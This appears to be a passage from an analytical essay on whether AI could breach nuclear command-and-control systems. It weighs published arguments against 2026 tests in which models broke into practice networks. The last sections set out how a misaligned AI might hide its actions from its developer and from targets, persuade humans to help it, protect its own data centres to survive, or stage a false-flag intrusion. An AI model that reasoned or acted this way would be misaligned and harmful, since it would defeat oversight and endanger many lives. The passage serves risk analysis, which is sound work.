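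The study is open to other objections. Human extinction is a very high threshold, and a war that killed billions would be a catastrophe even if the species recovered. The team also assessed nuclear war, pathogens and climate change separately, although a nuclear war could destroy the hospitals and governments that would have to contain a pandemic. The study's starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, a standard that favours the sceptics because people can reasonably worry about a danger that nobody has proved.

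Vermeer's conclusion is more cautious than the hypothesis. He thinks extinction through AI would be very hard but not impossible. He says the AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its actions from others, and be able to continue without people. Isolation mainly affects whether the AI could control the systems. Its ability to persuade people also matters here, because human help may be the only way into an air-gapped launch system.

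### Which reasons survive the 2026 tests

Several of the best-known arguments were made before the tests in which AI models took over practice networks. Rodriguez interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani on 24 November 2025, about four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Author and date | Main reason for doubting a successful attack | After the 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsay, 2019 | NC3 is very hard to reach and control covertly | Reaching it is still hard; working inside ordinary networks is much easier |
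| Lin, 2021 | Old NC3 is mostly disconnected, and launching needs people | The human checks remain; modernisation is reducing the disconnection |
| Goldstein and Salib, March 2025 | The weapons are not networked | Still true, but it covers only part of the system |
| Vermeer, 2025 | Nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone | Unaffected |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani, November 2025 | Redundancy, and no safe way to test | Largely intact |

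The tests most weaken arguments that rely on hacking being difficult. When Lindsay wrote, only highly skilled teams could get through a well-defended network. In 2026 a model did so on a practice network for less than $200. But the model had a live connection and nobody was watching, so the tests provide little evidence about whether an attacker can hide for months in a network that specialists monitor.

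They also strengthen Winter-Levy's view that flaws almost certainly exist in NC3. If AI quickly found unknown flaws in classified US systems, as an official reported in June 2026, it would be surprising for old command software to have none. Winter-Levy's case never depended on the software being free of flaws. The testing problem arises because attackers lack knowledge of the target, and no public test has shown an AI obtaining it.

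Lin's general scepticism about AI has held up less well. In the Hoover Institution interview, Lin described AI as something that works some of the time, without anybody knowing when or why. That unreliability is still a good reason to keep AI away from launch decisions, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who can use an unreliable tool if failed attempts do them little harm. By late 2026, the best models were also no longer very unreliable at breaking into ordinary company networks.

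### A rival state's AI and a misaligned one

The testing problem protects best against an attacker who fears retaliation. A government that tried to disarm a nuclear rival with the 33% chance of success in the earlier example would have about a 67% chance of failing, and might then lose its own cities. Most governments would refuse those odds, and they might refuse much better ones too. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would stake the country on an untested AI's claim to be certain.

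A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its makers didn't intend, may be more willing than a state to risk failure, because it has no cities to lose and copies of it might exist in several countries. If it wanted only to cause disruption, a 33% chance of success could be enough. It might even benefit from a failed attack. Lin's slides include the danger of a false-flag operation, in which an attacker tries to provoke nuclear use by making one country blame another. A clumsy intrusion discovered during a crisis could do this even if it disabled nothing.

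A misaligned AI that wanted to survive would also have strong reasons for caution, because it runs on data centres that need electricity, spare parts and people, and a nuclear war would destroy many of them. Until it met Vermeer's requirement of being able to carry on without people, an AI with long-term plans would probably prefer that nuclear weapons not be used. It might still want to disable them, for example to stop governments from threatening its data centres, but an attempt could alarm the states that own them enough to cause the war it was trying to avoid.

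This reasoning assumes an AI that plans well. A faulty one might pursue a narrow task without considering the consequences, so the threat of retaliation wouldn't deter it. For example, it could break into a military network to get something it needed for a task unrelated to nuclear weapons.

An AI acting alone also faces different physical obstacles from a major power. It has no spies or engineers and has to hide its actions from its developer as well as the target, so the first two premises are harder for it to satisfy. A misaligned AI inside a state's cyber programme would be more dangerous than either, because the state would supply the spies, the replica and the access, while the AI might not share the state's fear of retaliation.
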